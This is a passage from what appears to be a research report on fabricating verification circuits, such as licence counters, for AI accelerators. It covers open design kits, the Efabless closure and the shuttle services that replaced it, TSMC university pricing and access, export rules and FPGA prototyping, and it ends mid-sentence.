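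Huang gave the shortage of memory as one reason for not building Cramium's chip on an open process. A reader objected that Huang had assumed the 10 mm² available on free shuttle runs. The reader said a customer could buy a full mask set at 180 nm for under $90,000 and have 83 times as much space. Huang replied that such a large chip might sell for $200, compared with $5 for one made at 22 nm, and that hardly any ordinary customer would pay forty times the price for a layout they could audit. A treaty organisation might well pay $200, which is little compared with the price of the accelerator the chip would monitor.

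Researchers cannot build a data-centre accelerator on an open process. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, equivalent to 20 billion NAND gates. At 160,000 gates per mm², these would cover 125,000 mm², or about 146 times the largest area that chip factories normally print in one exposure (26 × 33 mm). Memory packs more tightly than logic, so this overstates the area, but not by enough to change the conclusion. An accelerator also needs very fast connections to its memory and to other chips. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) describes the circuits for these connections as possibly the biggest obstacle to more open designs, because they require expert analogue work and depend closely on the process. Researchers using an open process can still attach a licence counter to something like the students' matrix multiplier and test whether it stops the arithmetic, though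 not at the speed or scale of a data-centre chip.

### Open kits below 100 nm

In July 2022 Google announced an open kit for SkyWater's 90 nm process, SKY90-FD. Benini and colleagues did not include it in their April 2026 overview of open kits.

The most advanced candidate is a 55 nm kit from ICsprout, a foundry that Zhejiang University and the Zhejiang provincial government founded in 2021. ICsprout released the kit in October 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, with layout rules, transistor models, standard cells and input-output cells. At release, it lacked a tool for generating SRAM and a circuit for producing a fast internal clock. A first test chip had gone to the factory in June 2025, according to F-Si (2025), the organisation behind the Free Silicon Conference, and ICsprout tentatively planned a first shuttle for that December. ICsprout describes the kit as a preview that has not passed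 full silicon testing, and prohibits its use for commercial mass production. It developed the kit partly to protect Chinese users from foreign policies on open-source tapeouts. An inspector under a treaty between rivals may likewise want a kit that the other side cannot withdraw.

Benini and colleagues judged in April 2026 that practical designs on the 55 nm process were still some way off. They think an open kit between 65 and 28 nm would be a "game changer" and have collected more than 300 signatures for an open letter on the subject. They are using open tools with a confidential 22 nm kit to design SeyrITA, an AI chip. Improvements to the tools and their settings have raised its estimated clock speed from 231 to 360 MHz and reduced its size from 7.7 to 4.5 million gate equivalents. An outsider could inspect those tools but would still need GlobalFoundries' permission to rebuild the layout.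 Huang, writing about a later 22 nm chip with mostly open RTL in bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, estimates that open chipmaking could take more than a decade to support economically competitive products.

### Predictive kits

Researchers who want a layout at an advanced node without signing an agreement can use a predictive kit, which describes an invented process. The best known, ASAP7 from Arizona State University and Arm Research, imitates a 7 nm process with FinFETs, transistors whose channel stands up from the surface like a fin. SiliconCompiler's *Pre-Defined PDKs* lists ASAP7's transistor models, layout rules, checking scripts and standard cells. A team can therefore take the same RTL through synthesis, layout and sign-off, but no foundry can manufacture the result.

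An open process design kit gives a better idea of circuit area than node names do. A small NAND gate occupies 0.798 µm² in Nangate's library for a fictional 45 nm process, and 4.7 times as much in SKY130. The node names would suggest a factor of 8.3, the square of 130/45.

Predictive kits are most useful for comparing designs within the same imagined process. A team could lay out a block of an accelerator with and without a licence counter, and estimate how much area the counter adds and whether it lengthens the slowest path. Absolute figures are less reliable. The students' library changed the area by a third within a single real process, so an ASAP7 estimate could be at least that far off for an accelerator whose maker uses different cells. Predictive kits also provide no evidence about manufacturing defects or about secrets that a finished chip leaks through its power draw.

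Nobody can check ASAP7 directly, because the process it models does not exist. A researcher with a real 7 nm kit could run the same RTL through both kits and compare the results. Publishing the comparison would be difficult under the kind of agreement that kept the dimensions of a single 22 nm gate off a conference slide.

The Belgian research institute imec (2026) announced a predictive kit in February 2026 for A14, a generation beyond 2 nm, so that designers can explore and benchmark circuits before a factory can make them. In this kit, connecting transistors directly from the back of the chip reduces area by 18% and power by 7%, but imec has not yet validated the technology in hardware.

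## The closure of Efabless and the shuttles that followed

An open design kit lets anyone lay out a chip, but someone still has to collect the layouts, pay the foundry and deliver the finished chips to their designers. Efabless did this for SkyWater's SKY130 process from 2021 until it closed around 1 March 2025. SkyWater stayed in business, but some customers waited until December for chips it had already made.

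### What Efabless sold

Google paid for the first shared runs, so they cost designers nothing. Tim Ansell, then at Google, announced them on 30 June 2020, according to Zero to ASIC Course's *Shuttle*. Efabless reported in April 2021 that the first had gone to the factory. A research group could not count on a place on these runs, which Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* calls "lottery shuttles".

In May 2021 Efabless launched chipIgnite, a paid service that provided 100 packaged chips and five test boards for $9,750. According to Efabless' *Program Overview*, the customer paid a $200 deposit, put the design into a template, uploaded it and ran an automatic check. The balance was due when the run was ready for the foundry, so customers paid the full price months before they received anything.

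The template was a ready-made chip called Caravel, with 10 mm² left free for the customer's circuit. According to Efabless' *Chip Creation Made Simple*, Caravel supplied the power, clock, reset and 38 external connections. It also had a small RISC-V processor and a logic analyser that could watch 128 signals. A team testing a licence counter would have had to design only the counter, and could have used the processor to send it licences and read back the count.

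This convenience meant that one mistake in Caravel could spoil every project on a run. In 2022, tests of chips from the second free run revealed faults in the frame. Efabless resubmitted all the projects from its April and June 2022 paid runs at its own expense. Customers who had expected chips in August or October had to wait until early 2023.

Other delays were common. Efabless published planned delivery dates for five paid runs between November 2022 and June 2024 that carried chips for Tiny Tapeout, a project the engineer Matt Venn founded to make small designs cheap to manufacture. Judging by Tiny Tapeout's table of runs, all five were four weeks to seven months late.

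Tiny Tapeout divides one slot among many small designs. Its first chip, with 152 designs, went on a free Google run in September 2022, and Tiny Tapeout then bought chipIgnite slots. Each chip contains every design on the run, which brought the price down to as little as $100 per design. The FOSSi Foundation (2026) reports that one design, an animated tunnel by Sylvain Lefebvre, fits in 161 × 225 µm. At the density SkyWater quotes, that area holds about 5,800 gates. A licence counter would fit easily, but a standard AES cipher needs more than twice as much space.

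Efabless also sold *chipIgnite Mini*, which was between these two sizes and offered 2 mm² and 25 packaged chips for $3,500. Four customers shared a frame, and each received chips in which only its own project was active.

### The closure

Efabless announced on its website that it had shut down "until further notice" because of "funding challenges". Less than a month earlier, Michael Wishart of Efabless had promised a bright future for the company, citing 50 academic institutions among its users and 80 commercial designs taped out since its founding. Halfacree, in *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble*, cites unnamed sources who suggested that a grant the company was counting on had not arrived. This may be the same money as the funding round that, as Tiny Tapeout (2025) told its customers, had unexpectedly fallen through.

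The closure caught three Tiny Tapeout runs at different stages. SkyWater had finished the wafers for TT08, with 135 designs, and the chips were waiting for packaging. TT09, with 369 designs, was still in the factory, and TT10 was open for submissions. In June 2024 Efabless (2024) had promised the chips from TT08's run for February 2025 and those from TT09's for April. Tiny Tapeout said in *Efabless shuts down* that it did not know whether it would receive either set, and offered refunds if it could not ship them.

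### What customers eventually received

ChipFoundry, a company that Jeff DiCorpo and Mohamed Kassem started after the closure, acquired the TT08 chips and had them packaged. Tiny Tapeout received 100 packaged chips and 100 bare dies by late September 2025 and shipped its boards on 1 December, almost 15 months after submissions closed. The first tests showed working silicon, according to Tiny Tapeout's *News*.

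TT09 took longer. In September 2025, Tiny Tapeout thought SkyWater was unlikely to finish the original wafers. Tiny Tapeout had already resubmitted the run through a new service from the design software company Cadence. The service supplied only 40 bare dies per slot. At the end of November 2026, Tiny Tapeout's shop was selling TT09 boards for €300, probably with chips from the Cadence run.

Tiny Tapeout cancelled TT10 and moved most of the digital designs from all three runs to IHP's 130 nm process in time for a deadline on 28 March 2025, about four weeks after Efabless closed. It could move so quickly because it had already completed two experimental tapeouts at IHP, and because software can lay out a digital design again from its code. Tiny Tapeout could not move the analogue designs this way because their transistors are drawn individually.

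The IHP chips were packaged by February 2026, but customers could only borrow them, for up to two years, because the German research ministry had helped pay for the run on condition that nobody sold the chips or sent them outside the EU and Switzerland. Halfacree, in *Tiny Tapeout Opens an IHP Shuttle for Your Open Source Chip Designs*, adds that borrowers may not use the chips commercially or lend them to anyone without written approval. For people elsewhere, Tiny Tapeout planned to offer testing over the internet. This would be enough to check the logic of a verification circuit, but an inspector in the United States or China could not examine the chip under a microscope. The loan terms also make it awkward to run tamper-resistance tests that destroy the chip.

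Customers who had paid for boards could instead claim an equivalent place on a later run. Those who chose the November 2025 SKY130 run could get a board anywhere in the world, but had to wait until the second half of 2026.

### The replacement services

Chip designers now have four alternatives to Efabless. ChipFoundry is the closest, with SKY130 runs that still use the Caravel frame. It announced in September 2025 that it had bought Efabless's technology, including 15 patents (ChipFoundry, 2025). Cadence and SkyWater sell places on SKY130 runs without a frame. Ansell's new company, wafer.space, uses GlobalFoundries' GF180MCU process. IHP still runs its own shuttles.

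These are prices for a whole project at three of the services:

| Service | Process | Price | Area | Chips | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efabless chipIgnite (closed) | SKY130 | $9,750 | 10 mm² inside the frame | 100 packaged | $98 |
| Cadence and SkyWater | SKY130 | $10,000–12,000 | Up to 18.6 mm² | 40 bare | $250–300 |
| wafer.space, full slot on Run 1 | GF180MCU | $7,000 | 20 mm² | 1,000 bare | $7 |
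| wafer.space, quarter slot on Run 3 | GF180MCU | $2,000 if booked early | About 5 mm² | 1,000 bare | $2 |

At the IHP rates given earlier (€1,000–1,500 per mm²), a 10 mm² chip would cost €10,000–15,000. Very small designs cost far less. On its second IHP run in 2025, Tiny Tapeout charged €50 for one tile, its smallest unit of area, plus €100 for a board. Its SkyWater boards have gone from €250 to €300 since Efabless closed. Tiny Tapeout estimated in 2025 that it would need about 50 times its volume to get the price it had paid through Efabless.

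The low price per chip at wafer.space is somewhat misleading, because circuits take up more room on its process. Tiny Tapeout expected about half the density of SKY130, so a full slot holds roughly as much logic as the 10 mm² inside Caravel. Customers must also arrange packaging or pay wafer.space $1,500 to mount their dies on small circuit boards.

A thousand chips are still valuable for research on reliability. If all of them pass a test, the true failure rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence, compared with 7% for the 40 dies from Cadence. The standard error of an estimate of chip-to-chip variation also falls to about 2% of the estimate. For another $2,000, wafer.space sells an uncut wafer with every design from the run. A team could use one to map how a circuit's behaviour changes from the centre of the wafer to the edge, although the data would still come from a single batch.

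Each replacement also has its own risks. When ChipFoundry became its sponsor, Tiny Tapeout explained that ChipFoundry goes ahead with a run only if customers fill at least half the slots, and that it decides two months before the final deadline. Otherwise the designs move to the next run. ChipFoundry runs with Tiny Tapeout chips have been between two and six months apart, so a postponement could delay a team by about that long. The first run got enough commitments for ChipFoundry to confirm it early, according to Tiny Tapeout's *ChipFoundry Sky130 Shuttle Confirmed*.

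For its first run, wafer.space (2025) raised $55,500 through crowdfunding against a goal of $40,000. It extended the second run's submission deadline by two weeks because its own upload platform was late (Ansell (2026), in *Run 2 Deadline Update and Reminder*). Users of IHP's processes have also had delays. The designer mole99 had to postpone HeiChips, a 9 mm² chip of projects from a summer school, when its shuttle fell through, and later submitted it to IHP's low-cost run. Cadence warns that its delivery dates depend on SkyWater's production schedule.

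### Which runs have delivered

By early December 2026, researchers had chips from several of the new runs:

| Run | Submissions closed | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHP, April 2025 | March 2025 | February 2026 | Packaged |
| Cadence, first run | June 2025 | Expected September 2025 | TT09 boards on sale, probably from this run |
| IHP, September 2025 | September 2025 | Expected July 2026 | Delivery unconfirmed |
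| ChipFoundry, September 2025 | September 2025 | May 2026 | Boards on sale |
| ChipFoundry, November 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 | Boards on sale |
| wafer.space, Run 1 | November 2025 | April 2026 | Designers report working chips |
| wafer.space, Run 2 | July 2026 | Expected November 2026 | Tiny Tapeout planned to ship boards on 12 December |

The best evidence is for wafer.space. *Wafers received, sorting robot progress* (W and Ansell, 2026) reported on 19 April that the company had the cut wafers and would begin shipping that week, about a month behind its original target. The working Tiny Tapeout chip mentioned earlier came from this run. In the programme for the FOSSi Foundation's *ORConf 2026*, a conference on open-source chips held that September, Tim Edwards reported having packaged parts from the same run, with new memory and input-output cells, and a SKY130 test chip with analogue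 circuits. All the circuits on both worked.

The evidence that ChipFoundry's chips work is that Tiny Tapeout sells fully assembled boards with chips from both 2025 runs. It would be unlikely to sell them if the chips didn't work, but their being on sale is little evidence of how many of the designs work. The designs on each run, 237 in September and 316 in November, share the circuitry that connects them to the outside, so a single working design tests much of what the others depend on.

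wafer.space was the quickest, delivering wafers less than five months after submissions closed. ChipFoundry took about eight months on SKY130, and IHP took eleven. Researchers who want to correct a mistake and test the new version within a two-year grant therefore have little time to spare with either of the slower providers, even if neither run is late.

### Losing an intermediary or a factory

When Efabless closed, its customers lost their places on its shuttles, the packaging service and the low price. They could still have their layouts manufactured because SkyWater still ran the process. Tiny Tapeout could send TT09 back to the same factory within about four months, through a different company.

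Losing the factory would be worse, because if SkyWater stopped offering SKY130, its customers' finished layouts would be useless and each team would have to start again from the RTL on another process. The risk is hard to judge. SkyWater's stockholders approved a merger with IonQ, a quantum computing company, in May 2026, according to I-Connect007. A new owner may keep the process going for years, but researchers have no control over the decision.

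Even a change of intermediary can require design work. Berkeley's students stayed on SKY130, but Cadence had to help them convert their design scripts to a different set of standard cells. A team that had relied on Caravel would have more to do, since Cadence expects a complete chip. It would need its own input-output cells, clock, reset and a way to send data to the circuit, as well as a company to package the dies. The wafer.space template supplies some of this, but it arranges the connections differently and uses a process with larger transistors.

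A research group can prepare for these moves with little extra work by keeping the verification circuit's RTL separate from the code that connects it to a particular frame. It can also run that RTL through a second open kit before the first deadline, which would show early whether the circuit fits and how fast it might run. Tiny Tapeout took a similar precaution, at greater expense, when it made two trial chips at IHP. It has since spread its production further, sending 12 chips to three factories in 2025 (Tiny Tapeout's *2025 Year in Review*).

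Preparation of this kind preserves a design's logic better than its measurements. A licence counter that rejects forged licences on SKY130 should do the same on GF180MCU if the RTL is unchanged and the new layout passes its checks, but its speed and power draw will differ. Security features that depend on the physical properties of the transistors are harder to move. Cloneless1, a cipher chip on wafer.space's first run, protects its long-term secret with a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences between manufactured chips. If its designers had to change factories, they could reuse much of the code, but they would have to measure again whether each chip gives a stable output and whether different chips give different outputs.

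## What advanced-node fabrication costs and who gets access

Efabless and its successors sold places on 130 and 180 nm processes. TSMC makes Nvidia's A100, an AI accelerator from 2020, at 7 nm, and the later H100 on 4N, a custom version of its 5 nm process. Both use FinFETs, the upright transistors that chipmakers adopted at around 16 nm. Universities can also order small FinFET chips, down to 7 nm, if TSMC approves the project and the team can pay at least €49,050.

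### University prices at 16 and 7 nm

TSMC (2023) opened its FinFET processes to universities in February 2023. TSMC's *University FinFET Program* covers two nodes, 16 nm and 7 nm, each in a version for digital logic and another for radio circuits. Regional partners handle the applications. One of them is Europractice, and Europractice's *TSMC University FinFET Program* gives these prices:

| Process | Minimum area | Minimum charge | Each extra 0.1 mm² | Price of 10 mm² |
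|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm logic | 4 mm² | €59,550 | €1,448 | €146,430 |
| 16 nm radio | 4 mm² | €61,850 | €1,504 | €152,090 |
| 7 nm logic | 2 mm² | €49,050 | €2,384 | €239,770 |
| 7 nm radio | 2 mm² | €51,000 | €2,479 | €249,320 |

The last column is calculated from the others. A 10 mm² logic chip at 7 nm is 8 mm² over the minimum, so it costs €49,050 + 80 × €2,384 = €239,770. At 16 nm, the same size chip is 6 mm² over the minimum, so it costs €59,550 + 60 × €1,448 = €146,430.

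Extra area costs 65% more at 7 nm than at 16 nm, but the same circuit takes up less space. For a large design, 7 nm is cheaper per circuit if the layout shrinks by more than about 39%. Logic usually shrinks by more than that between these two nodes, while analogue circuits and the connections at the edge of the chip shrink much less.

Most verification circuits are so small that a team would pay only the minimum charge to fabricate one. The A100 has 54 billion transistors on 826 mm², or about 66 million per mm². At that density, the smallest 7 nm slot holds about 130 million transistors, nearly thirty times as many as the logic of Basilisk, the Linux-capable chip made in an open 130 nm process. A team fabricating a single licence counter would therefore pay the minimum of €49,050 and leave most of the slot empty.

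A research group whose design is smaller than the minimum area could fill the remaining space with other experiments. On its ordinary TSMC runs, Europractice lets customers combine separate designs in one submission, and adds a $1,000 checking fee if there are four or more. If the same rule applies to the university programme, four verification circuits could share a 7 nm slot for about €12,300 each, plus $250 each for checking.

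The 16 nm version of mini@sic, Europractice's scheme for small designs, is a cheaper way onto a FinFET process. Universities in the programme pay €16,850 for the first square millimetre and €1,685 for each further 0.1 mm². A 2 mm² chip therefore costs €33,700, compared with €61,850 for the 4 mm² minimum on a regular radio run. Above about 3.7 mm², the regular run is cheaper. Europractice scheduled six regular runs for 2026 but only two for mini@sic.

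These prices depend heavily on what TSMC is willing to charge universities. Outside the programme, the same square millimetre of 16 nm mini@sic costs Europractice's academic customers €26,592 after their usual discount. GlobalFoundries' older-generation 12 nm process costs €250,000 for 10 mm² at the discounted rate, about €10,000 more than the same area at TSMC's 7 nm. If TSMC ended its programme, a research budget based on current prices could fall well short.

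At the 7 nm logic rate, a chip the size of the H100 (814 mm²) would cost €49,050 + 8,120 × €2,384, or about €19.4 million. This is only an illustration, because no shuttle sells a slot that large. The chip would fill nearly all of the 858 mm² that a factory can normally print in one exposure, leaving no room for other designs to share the masks. The H100's circuits wouldn't fit in that area at 7 nm, because its 80 billion transistors would need about 1,220 mm² at the A100's density.

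### Costs that the price list leaves out

The largest omitted cost is usually the designers' pay. Suppose three engineers work for 18 months on a 4 mm² chip at 7 nm, and each costs the university €80,000 a year. Their pay comes to €360,000, while the silicon costs €96,730. A 130 nm design also takes time, but a FinFET layout has to satisfy many more rules, which the team must learn from confidential documents it can't discuss with outsiders. The team also needs commercial design software, since the open tools lack the foundry's sign-off checks for these processes. Universities get large discounts on the software, but somebody still has to install and maintain it.

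Almost every chip also contains circuits that its designers did not draw, such as the phase-locked loop (PLL), which turns a slow external clock into the fast one the chip runs on. PLLs are difficult analogue circuits that designers have to redo for each process. In the United States, the shuttle broker Muse and the design company True Circuits license them cheaply to universities, according to Design & Reuse's *Muse Semiconductor and True Circuits Announce New IP Access Program*.

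The connections to memory and to other chips are harder to get. The Taiwan Semiconductor Research Institute (TSRI), a public body that arranges chip fabrication for Taiwan's academics, supplies licensed blocks to research teams. The National Science and Technology Council's *115年度「高效能晶片關鍵技術與創新應用計畫」徵求公告* (2025), a call for proposals on high-performance chips, lists a PLL, fast standard cells and a memory generator for both 7 and 16 nm, as well as processors from Arm and others. In December 2025 TSRI was still negotiating with memory makers over controllers for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI accelerator. It was also evaluating circuits for PCIe, the standard link between an accelerator and its host computer, and for UCIe, a link between chips in one package.

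A licence counter needs none of these connections, but a guarantee processor can hardly do without them because it has to check all of an accelerator's traffic. A university could use a small chip with slow links to test such a processor's rules, but not to test whether it keeps up with the accelerator's real traffic.

Licensed blocks also put the schedule at risk when TSMC has to insert them into the university's layout, and each additional block increases that risk. Europractice warns that mistakes found after such a merge can make a team miss the run, and that TSMC wants the whole merge resubmitted even for a typo or a missing file.

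Finished dies need packaging and testing. Chips with many connections or high power use are often mounted face down on small metal bumps. On TSMC runs, Europractice allows four extra days for bumping, up to twelve for thinning the chips, and five working days to thin and saw every 200 bumped dies. The team also has to design a circuit board, and may need equipment that can measure signals at several gigahertz.

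Finally, the first chip may not work, and a second attempt at the 4 mm² design would bring the total silicon cost to €193,460. The delay may be a bigger problem than the added cost. For the April 2026 run at 7 nm, Europractice required reservations by 23 December 2025 and the final layout by 5 April. It expected to ship the chips on 6 August, four months after tapeout and almost five weeks later than chips from a 16 nm run with the same tapeout date.

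There was one more 7 nm run in 2026. Even if its layout deadline had been as late as mid-December, the same lead time would have closed reservations at the start of September. A team that received its chips on 6 August would have had under four weeks to package them, find the fault and decide to pay again, or else it had to wait for 2027. The delay used to be longer. Europractice's *2025 Run Schedules and Prices* shows only one 7 nm run that year.

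### Mask sets and complete commercial chips

Masks become much more expensive at small nodes because the factory needs more of them and each has to be more precise. TSMC's original 7 nm process uses ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm, which is too long to print the finest wiring in one exposure. The factory therefore splits such a layer across several masks and prints each one separately. From 5 nm on, TSMC prints the most critical layers with extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nm. This requires fewer exposures, but the masks are mirrors built from dozens of thin layers, and one tiny defect can ruin a mask.

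TSMC doesn't publish what a mask set costs. Figures in the trade press start at around $10 million for 7 nm and are several times higher for 3 nm. The articles often omit who made the estimate or whether it includes replacement masks, so the figures indicate little more than the order of magnitude. The best-documented price for a shared academic run is the Northwest AI Hub's $1.1 million or more for 28 nm, but a 28 nm process needs far fewer masks than 7 nm or 3 nm.

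Europractice's rule of thumb that a shuttle place costs 5–10% of a single-customer run does not give a credible cost for 7 nm either. Applied to the price of the smallest 7 nm slot, it would put a single-customer run at €0.5–1 million, less than the hub pays for its 28 nm masks alone.

Estimates for the design of a whole chip are easier to trace. Many come from International Business Strategies (IBS), a consultancy led by Handel Jones:

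| Node | IBS estimate in 2018 | Later IBS estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | $298 million | $217 million |
| 5 nm | $542 million | $416 million |
| 3 nm | $500 million to $1.5 billion | $590 million |
| 2 nm | None | $725 million |

IBS's cost estimates are for large commercial products. Its 2018 breakdown for 7 and 5 nm covers architecture, checking licensed blocks, verification, layout, software, prototypes and validation. Software and verification make up much of the total. The upper end of the early cost range for 3 nm was for a complex Nvidia GPU.

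IBS's 7 nm estimate fell by 27% within a few years, possibly because design tools and reusable blocks had improved. Its estimate for a newer node may likewise be too high for a company that starts a design a few years after the node's introduction. The estimates also depend on what IBS assumes about a typical product, and a simpler chip can cost a small fraction of the estimated amount.

A university test chip avoids most of this expense. It shares its masks with other designs, can have a single function, and can rely on a laboratory power supply and a cable to a laptop. The later IBS estimate for 7 nm is about 2,000 times the price of the 4 mm² slot. Neither figure measures the cost of adding a verification circuit to an accelerator that Nvidia is already designing. The shuttle price excludes the work of fitting the circuit into another company's chip, and the IBS figure mostly covers work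 Nvidia would do anyway.

### Approval, secrecy and export rules

Universities that can afford 7 nm fabrication still need TSMC's approval. Europractice's *Multi-Project-Wafer Prototyping* explains that TSMC reviews every request because it classes 7 nm as a leading node, and that only selected universities get access. When the programme launched, TSMC reserved FinFET manufacturing for "leading IC researchers" but promised the 16 nm design kit to students and teachers more widely.

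TSMC can therefore decide whether a project on controlling AI chips can have its own chip made at 7 nm. It also manufactures AI chips for Nvidia and other customers, some of whom might not welcome the research. A university with an established chip design group and a technical proposal, for example on low-overhead access control, would probably get access more easily than a policy institute with no record of producing working chips.

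After approval, the university signs a non-disclosure agreement and gets the design files through a secure platform run by imec, according to Europractice. As on other confidential processes, it can usually publish its RTL and the chip's measured speed and power, but not the layout. At 7 nm, it has to choose one of four fixed wiring stacks, which have 10 to 15 metal layers. Teachers can use a separate 16 nm package to give students practice with realistic design files, but its terms allow teaching only, so a team would have to get the research kit before it could manufacture a security block that a student designed in class.

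Export rules apply on top of TSMC's own conditions. Europractice requires export-control information from customers of several foundries, including IHP, whose most advanced process is only 130 nm. FinFET chips get more scrutiny. Under a January 2025 US Commerce Department rule, foundries must presume that a logic chip made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. The presumption can be overcome if, for example, the chip comes from an approved designer or an approved packaging company attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A 10 mm² test chip at the A100's density has about 0.7 billion, so it is unlikely to exceed that limit, but the attestation could be hard to get because shuttle customers often receive bare dies and have them packaged wherever it is cheapest.

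### Access in the United States, Europe and Taiwan

Universities in all three places can apply for 7 nm, and in each case TSMC makes the chips. The public support differs more:

| | Routes to FinFET silicon | Main public contribution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | TSMC's partners at 16 and 7 nm; Intel at 16 nm | Masks for shared runs at mature nodes |
| Europe | Europractice, with six regular runs at 16 nm and two at 7 nm in 2026 | A subsidised broker, software and training |
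| Taiwan | TSRI, with four runs a year at 16 nm and two at 7 nm | Research grants, licensed blocks and shared runs |

American universities can apply to TSMC through Muse or through Europractice, which also accepts North American members of the programme. Intel offers a university shuttle on Intel 16, a FinFET process developed from an earlier 22 nm process, and Berkeley students have made chips on it in a design course. Intel is the obvious alternative for a verification team worried about depending on Taiwan or on TSMC's approval, but it sells AI accelerators and so also has a stake in how they are regulated.

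The Northwest AI Hub's 28 nm shuttle is cheaper for its users and much narrower in purpose. The hub pays for the masks, and each team pays for its wafers and any later processing. Wong and Omid-Zohoor planned for 20 to 25 projects and set a target tapeout date of 10 November 2026. Europractice's 28 nm run with the same tapeout date should deliver at the end of January 2027, so the hub's users are unlikely to have wafers before then.

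Every project must add something to the finished silicon, such as a new type of memory, a sensor or an optical component. A purely digital licence counter would not qualify, but one that stored its remaining allowance in experimental memory on top of the chip might. Applicants must also join the hub and sign a confidentiality agreement with it, the wafer broker and TSMC. An earlier run at 40 nm included sixteen projects and went to the factory in January 2026.

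On 26 November 2026, Semiconductor Today's *California DREAMS and Pacific Northwest AI Hub unite to form expanded Microelectronics Commons Hub* reported that the Pacific Northwest AI Hub was merging with California DREAMS, the Defense Department-funded group behind MOSIS 2.0. The University of Southern California will lead the combined organisation, and customers will reach the shuttle through MOSIS 2.0. A single point of contact should help researchers find a suitable run, but the merger doesn't move the AI hub's own service to a more advanced node.

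The United States had planned a larger programme, the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which Congress funded through the CHIPS Act of 2022 and a non-profit called Natcast was to run. Natcast planned research facilities in New York, California and Arizona, and a service offering members design tools and places on shared wafers. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back up to $7.4 billion that its previous leadership had committed to Natcast, arguing that the government had set up the organisation unlawfully. Natcast laid off most of its staff and wound down. Its members lost a prospective route to fabrication, but none lost chips in production, which nearly happened to Efabless's customers. That leaves the patchwork that Khan criticised, in which each programme has its own node, funder and entry conditions.

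European academics can book most processes through Europractice. A consortium of five partners led by imec runs it, with funding from the Chips Joint Undertaking, an EU partnership for semiconductor research, according to *Europractice 2.0 secures EU funding until September 2028*. Europractice discounts ordinary runs for publicly funded research or teaching in the EU and 17 other countries, including the UK, Switzerland, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. A joint project by several treaty members might therefore have to book its chips through a European university.

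Britain is putting more money into skills. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to host £18m UK Advanced Chip Design Academy* describes a programme that will train designers and connect research with chip manufacturing. If the whole sum, a little over €20 million, were spent on silicon, it would pay for about 85 chips of 10 mm² at the 7 nm rate. A team short of engineers may gain more from the training than from free wafers.

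Taiwan combines access with research funding most directly. TSRI's 2023 service list, *電路設計、晶片製作及先進封裝服務平台*, had one run a year at 7 nm, two at 16 nm and three at 28 nm. The current call from the National Science and Technology Council lists two at 7 nm and four each at 16 and 28 nm. TSRI can also arrange a separate 16 or 28 nm run for a research team that needs one outside the normal schedule.

The grants last three years and pay up to NT$20 million a year, roughly $620,000, for a group of three to six linked projects. Teams in the computing strand are supposed to end with a prototype system that can run language models of more than 10 billion parameters at over 10¹⁵ operations per second. An H100 performs about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. If a team succeeds, verification researchers could experiment on an academic accelerator that is far closer to a data-centre product than a student's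 matrix multiplier is. They may have to wait until 2029, and the Council allows teams to demonstrate intermediate results in simulation. A foreign university can join a project by signing a letter of intent with the Taiwanese applicant.

Taiwan makes 90% of the world's chips at 5 nm and below, according to its National Science and Technology Council. The council writes that even there, academics lack the money and staff to use industry's most advanced processes.

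### Below 7 nm

No public programme in the three places offers universities a regular shuttle below 7 nm. Academics who get access to smaller nodes do so with a company's help. The 2024 DIGITIMES article *TSMC's 7nm bridges academia and industry in Taiwan* reported that a few Taiwanese academics could reach 4 and 3 nm by working with chip designers such as MediaTek. Most professors and students relied on TSRI, which was preparing its only 7 nm run of 2024, so anyone who missed it had to wait until 2025.

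Such partnerships may have become rarer since. According to *National Center for Instrumentation Research helps academia break 2D materials bottleneck* (Chuang, 2026), orders for AI chips are keeping TSMC's factories running almost without pause, and academics find it difficult to work with the company. This demand is therefore making research on chip fabrication harder, and Taiwan's public research institutes are becoming the better route for academics.

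Two newer schemes cover processes at 2 nm and beyond, but neither provides a place on a shuttle. In June 2026 the UK Semiconductor Centre signed a memorandum with Rapidus, a Japanese company that is developing a 2 nm process. Design & Reuse's *UK Semiconductor Centre and Rapidus partner to expand access* describes the memorandum as a way for eligible British organisations to approach Rapidus about manufacturing and prototypes. The agreement's main aim is to help industry, and Rapidus doesn't plan to begin operations until the second half of its 2027 financial year. In January 2027 Europractice will hold a workshop on imec's predictive design kit for A14, the generation after 2 nm, where participants can learn to design for the process but won't receive a chip.

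A researcher who wants measurements from the H100's generation of fabrication technology therefore needs a partner that already buys wafers made with it. The partner could reserve space for a security block on one of its own test chips, which might cost little if the space would otherwise go unused. But the partner would control the schedule, the surrounding circuits and much of what the researcher could publish. If the partner sells AI chips, a treaty member may reasonably ask someone else to reproduce the result, and only a handful of companies could do so.

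## What an FPGA prototype shows about a chip

A team with no such partner can still run its circuit in hardware by loading the RTL onto an FPGA. A small board costs a few hundred dollars or less and works well for testing whether a licence counter rejects forged licences, but measurements on it poorly predict the counter's size, speed and power use inside an accelerator.

### How an FPGA reproduces a circuit

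The basic part of an FPGA is the lookup table, a small memory that stores the output for every combination of inputs. Suppose the licence counter should allow an operation only if the accelerator has requested one and the allowance is above zero. These two conditions have four combinations, with the outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) shows how to build such a table from four memory bits and a selector, which uses the inputs to choose the bit to output. Storing 0, 1, 1 and 1 instead would make the same hardware an OR gate. A table with *n* inputs needs 2^*n* bits, so the six-input tables common in today's FPGAs hold 64 bits each.

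The FPGA also has flip-flops, one-bit memories that can take a new value at each clock tick. A 32-bit counter stores its count in 32 flip-flops, and lookup tables calculate the next count from the current one. The configuration file fills the tables and sets the switches in the wiring. The wiring takes up most of the programmable area.

Some circuits are wasteful to build from lookup tables. Multipliers used so many that manufacturers began to include ready-made multipliers in FPGAs, according to *A Quarter of a Century of Neuromorphic Architectures on FPGAs* (2025). Modern FPGAs also have fixed blocks of memory, and some have complete processors.

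If an FPGA and a chip made from the same RTL start with the same values and receive the same inputs at each tick, they will still agree after a million ticks. The clock can be much slower on the FPGA, as long as every signal arrives in time:

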